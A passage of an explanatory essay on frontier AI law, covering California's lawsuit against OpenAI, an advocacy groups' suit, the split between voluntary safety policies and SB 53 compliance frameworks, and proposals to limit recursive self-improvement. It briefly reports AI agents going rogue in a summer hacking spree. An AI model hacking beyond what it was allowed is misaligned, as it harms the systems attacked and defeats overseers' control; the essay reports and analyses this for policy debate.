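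Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A court order requiring these changes could matter more than any money the company has to pay, because OpenAI could not rewrite the order as it can rewrite its own framework.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes the last point, accusing OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over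 AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property.

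The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing for a sale of shares, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies must disclose serious risks to investors, so they cannot stop giving such warnings altogether. But if courts treat the warnings as evidence of wrongdoing, lawyers will probably advise companies to say less in documents they publish voluntarily.

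### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as a public document focused on "specific regulatory obligations", while the Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

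The split between voluntary policy and legal framework matters because SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law. Suppose a company promises to halt development of a Critical model, but only in its voluntary policy, and then continues anyway. The attorney general would have difficulty enforcing the duty to comply, because the company would argue that the promise was never part of its legal framework. The state could still accuse the company of deceiving the public, but would then face the problems of proof that SB 53 was supposed to remove.

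OpenAI may have published its separate document simply because the EU's code and California's law both cover risks that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. The timing, less than four months after the Midas Project's allegation, might suggest that OpenAI wanted to limit its legal exposure, but Anthropic made the same separation before anyone had accused it of breaking SB 53.

The arrangement has advantages. Readers can more easily see which promises a company regards as legal obligations, and a developer can set an ambitious goal without risking a fine each time it falls short. If every voluntary promise immediately became enforceable, a cautious company would publish only what it was certain to achieve, and the public would learn less about its plans.

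But the voluntary promises are probably weaker as a result. The duty to follow one's own framework was valuable because it could make the most demanding promises binding, including promises to delay. If those promises stay in a separate policy, the law mainly enforces what a company chooses to put in its compliance document. Legislators could fix much of this problem by extending the duty to any published commitment about catastrophic risk, though companies might respond by publishing fewer of them. Writing the most important requirements into law would be more reliable.

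### The November proposals

In November 2026, Amodei proposed "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" based on five principles. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also wants rules to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without human involvement.

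SB 53 already contains a version of the first principle. The last two would go much further, because a developer can comply with SB 53 and still build its next model as fast as it likes. Anthropic's delay of pretraining is voluntary, but a legal limit on development speed would also bind its American competitors.

OpenAI's leaders have moved toward a similar but less specific position. Altman and Brockman want a limit on superintelligence, which would require a shared measure of capability. The thresholds now in American law are based on computing power and revenue, which determine whom a law covers but are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

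Under their own frameworks, companies can raise a capability threshold when a model comes close to it, or lower their safeguards because a domestic rival has been careless. A common threshold would prevent both. Foreign developers would be harder to bind, so Amodei's broader plan includes coordination with China alongside export controls.

Thresholds would be difficult to word in a statute. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, and a legislature cannot correct a mistake that quickly. A legislature could instead write the duty into the statute and let a regulator set and update the thresholds, but the regulator would need experts who can judge the tests for themselves. Otherwise it would depend on the companies to tell it when they had crossed a threshold.

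A private agreement among the laboratories would be quicker to reach, but competitors that jointly agree to delay their products may violate antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Their legal risk would be much lower if a statute required or clearly authorised the delay.
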